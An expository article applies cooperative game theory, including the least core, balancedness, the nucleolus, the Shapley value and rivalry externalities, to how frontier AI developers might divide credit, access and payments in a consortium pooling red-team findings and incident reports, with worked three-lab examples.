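# Least-core payoff allocation for pooled safety data among frontier AI developers

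## The least core and the consortium it would hold together

The least core is a rule for dividing what a group earns by working together. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can form groups under binding contracts. Much of that field concerns how to split the proceeds so that no members have a reason to leave. Often, under every possible split, some members could do better by leaving and working among themselves. The least core consists of the splits that make the largest gain from leaving as small as possible.

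*If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) traces the idea that a division should survive such walkouts to Francis Edgeworth's 1881 writings on markets. *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts* (Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, 1977) worked out the geometry of the family of solutions that includes the least core, and later papers usually cite it for that work. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used the least core to assign credit to the features and training examples behind a model's output.

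Suppose a few frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, set up a safety consortium. Each lab contributes some mix of red-team findings (weaknesses that testers find by deliberately attacking a model), incident reports and computing power for tests. In return, it receives access to the pool, public credit or money. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

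No safety consortium is known to use the least core, but it is worth considering because the division of returns affects which labs stay. A lab with a large library of findings may conclude that it gives more than it gets, and two such labs may prefer to pool only with each other. Defection here means that one lab leaves, or that several leave together and pool only among themselves.

### Coalitions, values and excess

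A coalition S is any group of consortium members, from a single lab to the grand coalition N of all members. The value function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), which is what its members could achieve by pooling data only among themselves. The empty coalition has value zero. An allocation x divides all of v(N) among the members, and x(S) is the total that goes to the members of S, so x(N) = v(N).

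Take three labs, A, B and C, with libraries that partly overlap.

| Coalition | Findings held, counting duplicates | Distinct findings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 40 |
| A and B | 110 | 90 |
| A and C | 100 | 80 |
| B and C | 90 | 70 |
| A, B and C | 150 | 100 |

Each pair of labs has 20 findings in common, and 10 of those appear in all three libraries. Lab A has 30 findings that neither other lab has, Lab B has 20, and Lab C has 10.

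The same library of findings can have different values under different rules. In the fixed-credit game, a coalition's value is the number of distinct findings it holds, and the members divide that number because credit that goes to one lab cannot also go to another. A and B together are then worth 90. In the shared-access game, every member uses every pooled finding, so the value is the number of members times the number of distinct findings, and A and B are worth 2 × 90 = 180.

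The excess of a coalition is v(S) − x(S), what its members would gain by leaving. Suppose that in the fixed-credit game the consortium gives 40 to A, 35 to B and 25 to C. A and B together receive 75 but would have 90 on their own, so their excess is 15. They could leave, take 48 and 42, and both be better off. Testing the coalition's total is enough because the members can share out the excess among themselves once they have split off, as *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) explains.

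A coalition with positive excess blocks the allocation. The core is the set of allocations that no coalition blocks, which means that x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S. It may be empty. The e-core relaxes the condition by a fixed amount e, so that each coalition may fall short of its value by up to e:

> x(S) ≥ v(S) − e

The least-core value, e*, is the smallest e for which at least one allocation passes this test. The allocations that pass at e* form the least core.

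### The linear program

Computing the least core means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear:

> minimise e
>
> subject to x(N) = v(N)
>
> and x(S) + e ≥ v(S) for every proper, nonempty coalition S

A proper coalition is one that leaves out at least one member. For the three labs in the fixed-credit game, the program has four unknowns (three shares and e), one equation and six inequalities:

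> x(A) + x(B) + x(C) = 100
>
> x(A) + e ≥ 60, x(B) + e ≥ 50, x(C) + e ≥ 40
>
> x(A) + x(B) + e ≥ 90, x(A) + x(C) + e ≥ 80, x(B) + x(C) + e ≥ 70

Such a program always has a solution. Any division at all satisfies the inequalities once e is large enough, and e cannot fall without limit either. To see why, take a coalition S and the labs outside it. Between them they receive exactly v(N), so adding their two inequalities gives v(N) + 2e ≥ v(S) + v(N without S), or

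> e ≥ ½ [v(S) + v(N without S) − v(N)]

The right-hand side is half of what the members would gain in total if the consortium split into two groups. It is a fixed number, so e* is finite for every value function. *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (2019), a paper on sharing electricity reserves, also states this.

*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) illustrates the bound with a six-player game. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition they join, and all four together earn a bonus of 60 unless either of the other two players is present. Those two add 5 each. All six together are worth 50, the four useful players alone are worth 100, and the remaining pair is worth 10. The bound is half of 100 + 10 − 50, or 30, which is exactly the least-core value of this game.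 No division of 50 can satisfy both groups, because apart they could have 110. The least core splits the shortfall of 60 evenly by giving the four 70 and charging the pair 20, so each group gets 30 less than it could have alone.

Papers differ on whether the program's inequalities include S = N. Kera and colleagues leave it out, as above. Yan and Procaccia include it, as do Gemp and colleagues. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) also includes it, although the same three people wrote the paper that leaves it out. For S = N the inequality is x(N) + e ≥ v(N), and because x(N) already equals v(N), e must be at least zero. With N included, any game that has a nonempty core therefore has e* = 0, and its least core is the whole core. Without N, e* can be negative, in which case its size is the least any coalition would lose by leaving. The version without N is more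 informative for a consortium because it distinguishes a pool with some slack from one on the edge of breaking up.

### The sign of e*

A least-core allocation exists for every consortium, even when its members' interests clash badly, so its existence is no evidence that anyone will stay. If e* is zero or less, no coalition gains by leaving, and the least core lies inside the core. If e* is positive, the core is empty, so under every possible division at least one coalition would do better outside. A least-core division only limits the largest such gain to e*. The promise that no lab would defect therefore depends entirely on the sign of e*, which the value function determines regardless of how the money is divided.

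Yan and Procaccia interpret a positive e* as the smallest subsidy to each coalition that would bring the allocation into the core. A sponsor could more than cover this by paying e* to every lab, at a total cost of n times e* for n labs. An exit charge of e* on any departing group would also work, because the group would then gain nothing by leaving. In both cases, stability depends on a sponsor's money or an enforceable penalty, because the division alone does not provide it.

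Even where e* is favourable, many allocations usually share it, so adopting the least core does not settle how much each lab receives. In the six-player game, the most productive player receives 44 from the solver that Kera and colleagues used, 17.5 under a rule that picks the allocation with the smallest sum of squares, and 21.5 under the nucleolus, which minimises the largest excess, then the second largest, and so on. The largest excess is 30 in all three allocations. Labs would care a good deal about the difference between 17.5 and 44, so a consortium would also have to agree on a tie-breaking rule.

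The consortium would also have to decide whether a member can owe money. All three of those allocations give the two disruptive players a negative total. Gemp and colleagues require every share to be zero or more, which leaves less money to keep a group from breaking away. Under that restriction, the four useful players could receive at most 50, but they could earn 100 alone, so the largest excess would be at least 50 instead of 30.

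The usual alternative is the Shapley value, which pays each player its average marginal contribution over all the coalitions it might join. Most work on valuing data uses it. Yan and Procaccia object that the Shapley value measures importance and does not guarantee that suppliers will be willing to stay, and they recommend the least core for cases where data vendors could opt out. In the six-player game, the Shapley value leaves a largest excess of 56, nearly twice the least core's 30, which supports their objection. That game was built to make the two rules disagree, and the gap can be smaller or absent elsewhere.

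### What the promise takes for granted

Moving from "no coalition has positive excess" to "no lab will leave" requires four assumptions, and each is open to question for AI developers.

The labs have to know v(S) for every coalition, including those that will never form. Even in the three-lab example, somebody must compare A's library with B's to learn that the two overlap by 20, and the labs may not want to show each other their libraries before they have a deal. Other values are even harder to determine. Yan and Procaccia point out that researchers can measure what a set of features is worth by running a model on that set alone, whereas nobody can know which tasks a subset of a company's employees would have completed alone. Most of what a safety consortium produces looks more like the second case, because nobody can run a test to measure how many incidents A and C would have prevented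 without B.

Payoffs must be transferable, so that the members of a coalition can pass value among themselves in any amount. Money comes close to meeting this requirement, and credits for computing time might too. Access to findings does not, because a lab cannot hand over half of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards), and nobody can take it back once a competitor has read about it. Public credit is also hard to transfer, since outsiders award much of it. A consortium that rewarded members only with access and reputation could not carry out most of the allocations that the program produces.

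The least core assumes that agreements are binding, and its inequalities test only whether a group would rather sign a separate deal. They do not cover a lab that signs, stays and collects its share but withholds its most embarrassing findings, though this is defection in the ordinary sense. For safety data, where the worst findings are often the most useful to others, such withholding may be the more likely failure.

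Finally, the value of a group that leaves must not depend on what the remaining members do, because the function v gives each coalition a single number. In the example, A alone is worth 60 whether or not B and C keep pooling. That is reasonable for a count of findings but doubtful for companies that sell competing products, because A's prospects outside may depend on how much B and C learn from each other after A leaves.

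### Who counts as a player

The players so far have been a small number of labs. Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, names six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With n players the program has 2ⁿ − 2 inequalities, which makes 62 for six labs and 1,022 for ten. An ordinary computer can solve a program of that size instantly. Finding the 62 values for six labs is hard, because each is the value of a smaller consortium that nobody has tried.

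In the machine-learning literature, the players are usually much smaller than a lab, such as single features or data points. Yan and Procaccia computed exact least cores for datasets with 10 to 14 features, which require at most 16,382 inequalities, and then turned to games with 200 to 1,000 individual data points as players. A game with 200 players has more than 10⁶⁰ coalitions. A safety consortium would face the same growth if it treated single red teams or test items as players. The three labs produce six inequalities, but the 150 entries in their libraries would produce more than 10⁴⁵. Listing that many coalitions is infeasible, though valuing any one of them may be easy, since it only requires counting the distinct findings in it.

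The meaning of a positive excess also changes. A test item cannot refuse to contribute or leave, as a red team might, so a set of findings with positive excess threatens the consortium only if some lab or group of labs controls that set.

The two levels are still linked. Suppose an allocation satisfies the inequalities for every set of findings, and each lab collects the shares of its own findings. The labs' payoffs then satisfy the inequalities for every group of labs at the same e, because the findings held by a group of labs are one of those sets. The reverse does not hold. The e* of the game among findings is therefore never lower than the e* of the game among labs, and a positive e* among findings does not establish that any lab would want to leave.

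## When a stable division of pooled safety findings exists

With the same three libraries, a stable division exists in the shared-access game but not in the fixed-credit game. If A, B and C divide a fixed amount of credit, at least one of them would do better alone under every possible division. If each lab can use every finding, no group gains by leaving, even without payments between labs. A theorem from the 1960s explains the difference.

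### The Bondareva-Shapley theorem

The Soviet mathematician Olga Bondareva and Shapley (1967, *On balanced sets and cores*) independently found a way to tell whether a game has a nonempty core without searching for an allocation. Their test compares v(N) with what the labs could earn by dividing their time among smaller coalitions.

A balanced collection is a list of coalitions with a positive weight on each, chosen so that the weights of the coalitions that include any given lab add up to one. The weights can stand for fractions of a year. If A, B and C each work alone all year, the three single labs form a balanced collection with weights of one. If each of the three pairs works together for half the year, the pairs form another, because every lab belongs to two of them. The core is nonempty if and only if every balanced collection, with weights λ(S), satisfies

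> sum of λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)

If x is in the core, each coalition S receives at least v(S), so for any balanced collection the weighted sum of the values v(S) is at most the weighted sum of the payments x(S). The weights on the coalitions containing any given lab add up to one, so the weighted sum of the payments is x(N), which equals v(N). A single balanced collection worth more than v(N) therefore rules out every core allocation. Conversely, a core allocation exists whenever no balanced collection is worth more than v(N). Bondareva proved this using the duality theorem of linear programming, as Mizutani, Lee and Nishino (1994) recount.

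Only the minimal balanced collections, those that contain no smaller balanced collection, need to be checked. Each has a unique set of weights and at most n coalitions, according to *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025). For three players, there are five such collections apart from the one consisting of N alone, and *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) lists the five corresponding inequalities.

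The same collections also determine e*. Allowing every coalition to fall short by e lowers the weighted sum by e times the total weight, so each collection sets a lower bound:

> e ≥ [sum of λ(S) v(S) − v(N)] / [sum of λ(S)]

By duality, e* is the largest of these bounds. The bound for a consortium that splits into two groups is the special case of two coalitions, each with a weight of one. The calculation for the three labs follows.

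| Coalitions | Weight on each | Fixed credit: weighted value (limit 100) | Bound on e | Shared access: weighted value (limit 300) | Bound on e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C | 1 | 150 | 16 2/3 | 150 | −50 |
| A and B; C | 1 | 130 | 15 | 220 | −40 |
| A and C; B | 1 | 130 | 15 | 210 | −45 |
| B and C; A | 1 | 130 | 15 | 200 | −50 |
| A and B; A and C; B and C | 1/2 | 120 | 13 1/3 | 240 | −40 |

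The fixed-credit game fails all five tests and the shared-access game passes all five.

The last row matters because it can show that no stable division exists even when no actual split of the consortium would raise the total value. Suppose the combined findings of any two of three labs are enough to earn a safety certificate worth 100, and one lab alone earns nothing. Splitting the consortium never raises the total above 100. But the three pairs, each given half weight, are worth 150 in total, so the core is empty. Under any division of the 100, some pair receives at most 66 2/3 and could get 100 by dropping the third lab.

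The number of minimal balanced collections grows fast with the number of players, and researchers have generated the full list only for up to seven, according to *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (2025). That covers a consortium the size of the Frontier Model Forum, although solving the linear program directly would be less work. The collections are more useful for explaining to the members why no division will satisfy them.

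### Convex games

Convex games always have a non-empty core. A game is convex if a lab's marginal contribution, the value it adds to a coalition by joining, never falls as the coalition grows. If the labs in a convex game join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid its marginal contribution, the payments form a core allocation.

To see why, take any coalition S. When a member of S joined, the group already included every earlier member of S, and perhaps some other labs. By convexity, the new member added at least as much to that group as it would have added to the earlier members of S alone. The amounts they would have added to S alone sum to v(S), so S receives at least v(S).

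In the fixed-credit game, by contrast, a lab adds less as the group it joins grows. Lab A adds 60 findings when it is alone, 40 when it joins either B or C, and 30 when it joins both, because the others already hold more of what it brings. The game is therefore not convex, but it could still have a core. Dehez and Pacini calculate that, among three-player games in which separate groups never lose by merging, only 30 per cent of those with a core are convex, assuming all values of the pairs are equally likely.

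### Dividing a fixed amount of credit

The labs hold 150 entries but only 100 distinct findings. A finding that two labs hold earns credit only once inside the consortium, but each lab earns credit for it outside. If any two libraries share a finding, the labs' separate values therefore add up to more than v(N), and the core of the fixed-credit game is empty.

This result depends on outsiders giving a lab full credit for a finding that a competitor also made. If they credited only the first lab to report a finding, inside the consortium or out, the labs' separate values would add up to 100. Each lab could then keep its own credit, and no lab would gain by leaving.

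Under the original rule, the three single labs set the highest bound on e, 16 2/3. To reach it, an allocation has to give each lab exactly 16 2/3 less than it would have alone:

> x(A) = 43 1/3, x(B) = 33 1/3, x(C) = 23 1/3

These shares add up to 100. Each pair would gain 13 1/3 by leaving, which is less than 16 2/3, so the allocation satisfies all six inequalities and is the only one in the least core. Every lab and every pair would still do better by leaving. A pair that left would also split up, since A and B have 90 together but a combined 110 if they separate.

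Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, define the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment, made on condition that nobody leaves, that gives the game a core. Here the sponsor has to pay 50, which raises the total from 100 to 150. The labs can then receive 60, 50 and 40, and no pair could get more by leaving.

Two general bounds from the same paper confirm that the subsidy is 50. The subsidy must be at least the total amount the players would gain by splitting up, which is 150 − 100 = 50. It need not exceed n times e*, the amount a sponsor would spend by paying e* to every lab, which is 3 × 16 2/3 = 50. Bachrach and colleagues define the least core only over allocations that give each player at least its stand-alone value. No such allocation exists in this game, but the argument for the upper bound works without that restriction.

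The subsidy would be half the value of the whole pool, and it would only make the labs indifferent between staying and leaving. In any fixed-credit game, the subsidy equals the number of duplicate entries, so it grows as the labs' libraries overlap more. A sponsor that pays every lab its stand-alone value also satisfies every larger group, because a group never holds more distinct findings than the sum of its members' separate counts.

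Even without overlap, some consortia need a large subsidy to be stable. In the certificate example, splitting up would not increase the total value, yet the required subsidy is again 50. For games in which separate groups never lose by merging, Bachrach and colleagues prove that the required subsidy is at most (√n − 1) times v(N), and they construct large games that come close to this limit. With six labs, the limit is about 1.45 times the value of the pool.

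The money could also come from the members. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes a 2009 proposal by Bejan and Gómez to raise the value of the grand coalition by taxing individual players. In a voluntary consortium, this would work only if a lab still owed the tax after leaving.

In *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, Shapley and Shubik (1966) studied trade without the usual assumption that people prefer mixtures to extremes. They showed that an economy with enough participants still has an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset. Later authors trace the e-core to that paper, and credit the least core jointly to it and to work by Maschler and colleagues, which RAND issued in 1977 and a journal published in 1979. Shapley and Shubik's result depends on large numbers of traders, so it offers little reassurance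 to a consortium of six companies.

### Giving every lab the whole pool

In the shared-access game, the value of a coalition S is |S| f(S), where |S| is the number of its members and f(S) is the number of distinct findings it holds. If every lab receives the whole pool and no lab pays another, each lab's share is f(N), which is 100 in the example.

This division is in the core for any number of labs. The shares add up to |N| f(N), which is v(N). A coalition S receives |S| f(N) inside and could have |S| f(S) outside, so its excess is

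> |S| f(S) − |S| f(N) = −|S| [f(N) − f(S)]

The excess is zero or negative as long as f never falls when a coalition adds findings and a lab loses nothing when a competitor learns what the lab knows. The proof works for any measure of usefulness that meets these conditions, not only a count, and it does not require the game to be convex.

*Data games* (Dehez and Tellone, 2008) reaches a similar result for chemical companies. The European Union's REACH regulation required the industry to submit detailed analyses of about 30,000 substances, and firms that already held some of the data had to decide what the others owed them. In the model, a coalition's cost is what it would spend to reproduce the data it lacks. Sharing everything without compensation is always in the core, because no coalition can do better than paying nothing.

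A core allocation may also include payments, but only for data that no other lab can supply. In the shared-access game, a lab's share cannot exceed v(N) minus what the other labs could get without it. For A this limit is 300 − 140, or 160. Of that, 100 comes from A's own access and 60 from its 30 unique findings, each of which two other labs use. If at least two labs held every finding, each lab's limit would be 100 and the core would contain only free sharing. Dehez and Tellone prove the same result for their model.

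Free sharing is stable in the example but does not give the largest margin. A and B would lose only 20 between them by leaving together, since they already hold 90 of the 100 findings. The table of balanced collections gives e* = −40, and two collections set that bound. The three pairs can meet it only if A and B together receive 220, A and C receive 200, and B and C receive 180. The result is

> x(A) = 120, x(B) = 100, x(C) = 80

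Every lab still has the whole pool, worth 100 to each, and C pays A 20. Any departing group now loses at least 40, twice the minimum loss without the payment.

Free sharing also gives members no reason to turn a new lab away. If every coalition lets its members use all its findings, no member's share falls when another lab joins. A rule with this property is called a population monotonic allocation scheme. *Information Sharing Games* shows that a game has such a scheme if and only if it can be derived from the paper's model of players pooling what they know.

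A real consortium would probably offer both access and credit. Suppose each distinct finding also brings its coalition a fixed amount of credit, worth w times as much as one lab's access to that finding. A and B together and C alone would then have a combined value of 220 + 130w, while the full consortium would have 300 + 100w. The full consortium's value is at least as high as long as w is no more than 2 2/3. The other four conditions for a nonempty core are less strict, so a stable division exists for any w up to that limit.

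### The cost of disclosure

Sharing also has costs, such as legal exposure and leaked know-how. Let k be what a lab loses only by disclosing to others, measured in the same units as findings. A lab that pools with anyone bears it, and a lab that works alone does not:

> v(S) = |S| [f(S) − k] for two or more labs
>
> v(S) = f(S) for one lab

The full consortium is now worth 300 − 3k, while the three labs alone are still worth 150. The first balancedness condition requires 150 ≤ 300 − 3k, so the core is empty once k exceeds 50. The conditions for a pair and a single lab fail only when k passes 80, 90 or 100. The variable k cancels out of the condition for the three pairs. The least-core value rises with k, from −40 at k = 0 to −30 at k = 20, and reaches zero at k = 50.

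The limit of 50 is the average number of new findings that a lab gains from the pool. A gains 40, B gains 50 and C gains 60. Above this limit, the labs' combined value is higher when they work separately than when they pool their findings, so no division could keep them all in the pool.

The limit can be much lower for other libraries. Suppose A and B hold the same 100 findings and C holds none. If A works alone while B and C pool, the total is 300 − 2k, compared with 300 − 3k if all three pool. The core is then empty for any positive k, because A learns nothing from the consortium and C can get all 100 findings from B.

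Costs that a lab would also bear alone have no such effect. Suppose each lab spends 30 on its own red team whether or not it joins. The value v(S) of every coalition S then falls by 30 per member. If each lab's share also falls by 30, x(S) falls by the same amount as v(S), so every excess is unchanged, and so is e*. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) lists this property of the nucleolus as covariance.

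The distinction matters for disclosure law. If a regulator required all developers to publish incident reports, members and non-members alike would face the legal exposure from those reports. A lab would then bear that part of k even on its own, so avoiding it would no longer be a reason to leave.

### The Shapley value and the nucleolus

Without the sharing cost, the main rules give the following results in the shared-access game.

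| Rule | A | B | C | Smallest loss to any departing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sharing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 115 | 100 | 85 | 35 |
| Nucleolus | 120 | 100 | 80 | 40 |

The nucleolus is the only least-core allocation here, so no tie-breaking is needed. The Shapley value is also in the core because this game is convex. Each lab adds more to larger groups: A adds 60 alone, 130 to B, 120 to C and 160 to B and C together, and the contributions of B and C rise in the same way. In a convex game, paying each lab what it adds on joining gives a core allocation for every order of arrival, and the Shapley value is the average of these allocations over all orders. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that this value lies at the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points.

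In the fixed-credit game, the rules all give the same division. The Shapley value splits the credit for each finding equally among the labs that hold it. A holds 30 findings alone, shares 10 with B only and 10 with C only, and shares 10 with both. It therefore receives 30 + 5 + 5 + 3 1/3, or 43 1/3, which is also its least-core share. The divisions match because the findings in this example overlap in a regular pattern. As a result, the least core adds nothing to the other rules in the one game where these labs cannot agree on a stable division.

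(The nucleolus here is what specialists call the prenucleolus. The strict version considers only allocations that give every lab its stand-alone value, and the fixed-credit game has none.)

The Shapley value and the nucleolus diverge when labs duplicate each other's work. Suppose A and B hold the same 50 findings, C holds none, and all three share access. The Shapley value gives A and B 58 1/3 each and C 33 1/3. A and C would then receive 91 2/3 together, but they could get 100 by leaving B out. The only core allocation, which the nucleolus selects, is 50 each, with no payment to A or B.

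Dehez and Tellone see outcomes like this as a reason to prefer the Shapley value, which they consider fairer even if its allocation falls outside the core. In their example, one firm owns all the data and another owns all but one item. The core allows compensation only for the first firm, and the nucleolus makes the second pay as much as firms that contributed nothing. Their objection would matter in a safety consortium, where two labs may spend heavily on testing and discover the same flaws. Paying them nothing for the overlap keeps the current pool stable but gives them little reason to repeat the work the following year.

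The nucleolus selects a single allocation in every game, and that allocation is in the core whenever the core is nonempty. It is also consistent. If some labs leave with their shares and the rest apply the rule again to what remains, nobody's share changes, provided the new calculation includes any deals the remaining labs could still make with the departed labs at those same shares. Iñarra and colleagues report Sobolev's theorem that no other single-valued rule combines this kind of consistency with covariance and independence from the players' names.

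The Shapley value instead offers additivity. If a consortium kept separate accounts for jailbreaks and incident reports, applied the rule to each, and added up the results, every lab would receive the same amount as under one combined account. The nucleolus lacks this property, and it is harder to approximate when there are too many coalitions to list.

The Shapley value is often stable, but not always. Dehez and Pacini calculate that, among the three-player games described above that have a core, it lies in the core 64 per cent of the time. They treat all values of the pairs as equally likely, which nobody has reason to believe of AI labs. A consortium that uses the Shapley value would have to check it against the core inequalities each time.

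### Credit, access and compute as payment

The least-core allocation in the shared-access game requires C to give A something worth 20, and the calculation assumes that A gains as much from the transfer as C loses. If the labs will not use money, they can offer access, computing time or public credit instead.

Tiered access can punish or exclude a member, but it cannot compensate another. The consortium could withhold 20 findings from C, for example, but that would lower C's payoff by 20 without raising A's.

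Without payments, each member of a coalition S receives f(S) − k, and a group will leave only if all its members gain. No group of two or more labs can gain by leaving, because f(S) is never larger than f(N). Only a lab that leaves to work alone can gain, and it does so once k exceeds the number of findings it learns from the pool. Lab A learns the least, 40 findings, so it is the first to leave, when k passes 40. With payments, the consortium would have lasted until k reached 50.

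One lab's departure can end the whole pool. When k = 45, each lab gets 55 in the consortium, but A leaves because it gets 60 alone. B and C could continue together, but each would get only 70 − 45 = 25, while B gets 50 alone and C gets 40. They therefore separate too, and the total falls from 165 to 150. A transfer of 5 from C to A would have prevented this and still left C 10 better off than alone.

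Computing time could serve as that payment even if some of its value is lost in the transfer. A lab with large data centres may value an extra hour of computing less than the lab that gives it up. If A values the time half as much as B and C do, the consortium stays together up to k = 47.5. At that point B can give up at most 2.5 and C at most 12.5, and A needs 7.5, which is half of their sum. Computing time therefore preserves most of the benefit of payments, provided the labs can agree on how much value is lost.

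Public credit comes from outsiders, so it would work more like a subsidy than a transfer from C. C may lose nothing if the consortium lists A first on a joint publication. This credit could keep A in the consortium at k = 45 if A valued it at 5 or more.

The theory does extend to games without payments. In 1967, Herbert Scarf developed a procedure that finds a core allocation in any such game that satisfies a suitable version of balancedness, as Mizutani and colleagues describe. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, gave another proof with a similar algorithm. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) obtains a counterpart to the e-core by subtracting e from the payoff of each member of a departing coalition, instead of once from the coalition's total. For a consortium that rewards its members only with access and recognition, e would measure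 how much every member of a departing group could gain at the same time. The single linear program used for the allocations above would not be enough to find it.

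## Proofs for labs that compete with each other

When labs compete, a single value v(S) for each departing group is not enough, because a lab that leaves does worse if its rivals keep pooling their data than if they split up too.

Economists call this kind of effect an externality. Thrall and Lucas introduced the partition function in 1963 to describe it. This function assigns each coalition a value that depends on how everyone else is grouped. The core and least core need a single value v(S) for each coalition, so using them requires an assumption about how the outsiders are grouped.

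### What outsiders do after a group leaves

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, review the main assumptions:

- **Worst response.** The leavers count only on what they would get if the outsiders set out to minimise their payoff. Aumann proposed this in 1959.
- **Staying together.** The outsiders remain one coalition, as in a 1983 paper by Hart and Kurz.
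- **Splitting up.** Every outsider ends up alone. Hart and Kurz also studied this case, as did Chander and Tulkens in 1997.

If one lab's gain is a rival's loss, mergers among the remaining labs hurt those that leave the consortium. Leavers therefore get the lowest value if the remaining labs stay together and the highest if they split up, so the core is largest in the first case and smallest in the second. A proof that a core exists when the remaining labs stay together is weak reassurance, because real leavers may hope for a better response, but a proof that the core is empty even then is strong evidence against stability.

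The order reverses where mergers help outsiders. In a Cournot market, firms compete by choosing how much to produce. A merged group produces less, which raises the price for everyone. *Coalitional Beliefs of Cournot Network Agents* (2012) considers a case where only the number of outside coalitions matters. A group of s firms out of n stays if it expects the others to form more than 2(√(n/s) − 1) coalitions. For example, one firm out of six stays if it expects at least three coalitions.

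A group considering leaving may also be unsure how the others will regroup. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each group assign probabilities to the possible groupings and use the resulting expected value. These probabilities may be wrong, so a group can leave or stay by mistake. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) compares prudent leavers, who expect the worst regrouping, with optimistic ones, who expect the best.

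### The three labs as rivals

Suppose that in the shared-access game each lab also loses r times the average number of findings its two rivals hold. There is no rivalry when r = 0, and when r = 1 a lab gains nothing if all three learn the same number of new findings. Suppose also that the labs outside a coalition stay together.

If all three pool everything without payments, each lab and its rivals have 100 findings, so each gets 100 − 100r. If A and B leave C out, each of them has 90 findings, and its rivals have 90 and 40, an average of 65. Each then gets 90 − 65r. By excluding C, A and B each lose the 10 findings that only C holds, but they lower their rivals' average by 35. They gain if 35r exceeds 10, or equivalently if r exceeds 2/7.

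A and C would gain by excluding B only when r exceeds 4/7, and B and C would gain by excluding A only when r exceeds 6/7. As rivalry increases, the lab with the least to offer is the first one the others would gain by excluding.

With payments, the values are:

> v(N) = 300 − 300r
>
> v(A and B) = 180 − 130r, v(A and C) = 160 − 130r, v(B and C) = 140 − 130r
>
> v(A) = 60 − 70r, v(B) = 50 − 80r, v(C) = 40 − 90r

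The five balanced collections again decide whether the core is empty.

| Coalitions | Weight on each | Weighted value (limit 300 − 300r) | Condition holds up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C | 1 | 150 − 240r | r = 2.5 |
| A and B; C | 1 | 220 − 220r | r = 1 |
| A and C; B | 1 | 210 − 210r | r = 1 |
| B and C; A | 1 | 200 − 200r | r = 1 |
| A and B; A and C; B and C | 1/2 | 240 − 195r | r = 4/7 |

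The core is non-empty up to r = 4/7 and empty beyond it, although splitting up would not raise the labs' total until r passes 1. At r = 0.7, full pooling is worth 90. A and B could get 89 without C, so C can keep at most 1. By the same reasoning, B can keep at most 21 and A at most 41. These limits add up to only 63, so any division of 90 gives some lab more than its limit, and the other two could do better without it.

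Payments matter most when r is between 2/7 and 4/7. At r = 0.4, each lab gets 60 from free sharing. If A and B excluded C, they would get 64 each and C would get 4. C can avoid exclusion by paying A and B 4 each, which leaves it with 52.

The least-core division is the same at every r from 0 to 1. C pays A 20, and B neither pays nor receives anything. Only the margin changes, with e* = −40 + 70r. A consortium could therefore compute the right payments without knowing how strong the rivalry was, but it couldn't tell whether those payments would keep the members from leaving.

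The assumption about outsiders does not change the 4/7 limit, because when two labs leave, the third is alone under any assumption. The assumption affects only the value of a lab that leaves by itself.

| Lab that leaves | The other two stay together | The other two split up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 − 70r | 60 − 45r |
| B | 50 − 80r | 50 − 50r |
| C | 40 − 90r | 40 − 55r |

If A believes that B and C will stay together with probability p, its expected value is 60 − (45 + 25p)r. B and C would both prefer to keep pooling unless r exceeded 4/3, so staying together is the more credible assumption here.

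With more labs, there are more groups whose value depends on whether the labs outside the group stay together or split up. If six labs have 10 findings each and no overlap, three of them gain by leaving only if r exceeds 1 when the other three stay together, or 5/7 when the other three split up. But the core becomes empty at r = 5/9 under either assumption, because above that value five labs gain by shutting out the sixth.

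### Whether a breakaway group would last

A core test checks whether a group would gain by leaving, assuming that the group then keeps to its own agreement. Yang and Kandasamy (2026) argue in *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* that this assumption makes the core a poor guide when rivalry is strong. In their model, as in the example above, a participant's payoff is the number of goods it holds minus a weighted count of its rivals' goods. Participants swap copies one for one, without money.

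In the paper's example, four participants each hold one unique good and lose 0.9 for every good a rival holds. If everyone shares everything, each gets 4 − 12 × 0.9 = −6.8. Three of them could leave and get −3.3 each, and two of those three could then leave and get −1.6 each. The leavers gain only because there is less sharing. But any swap benefits the two who make it, since each gains 1 and loses 0.9. A member of the breakaway group therefore has a reason to go back and trade with the participant it shut out.

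The same happens among the three labs at r = 0.4. Suppose A and B have excluded C, and each gets 64. If A then secretly swaps 10 findings with C, A holds 100, C holds 50 and B still holds 90. A's payoff rises to 72 and C's rises from 4 to 12, while B's falls to 60, its payoff in the full consortium. If B foresees this, it has little reason to leave with A. Exclusion is a serious threat only if A and B can make a binding agreement not to trade with C.

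Yang and Kandasamy therefore use a different test, which counts an outcome as stable when no two participants can both gain from another swap. Their protocol reaches such an outcome, and nobody does better by staying out or by refusing a proposed swap while the others accept. A stable outcome can still leave everyone worse off. With three participants and the same rivalry of 0.9, each starts at −0.8 and ends at −2.4 after all the swaps. The planner also has to know who holds what, which is a large assumption for unpublished safety findings.

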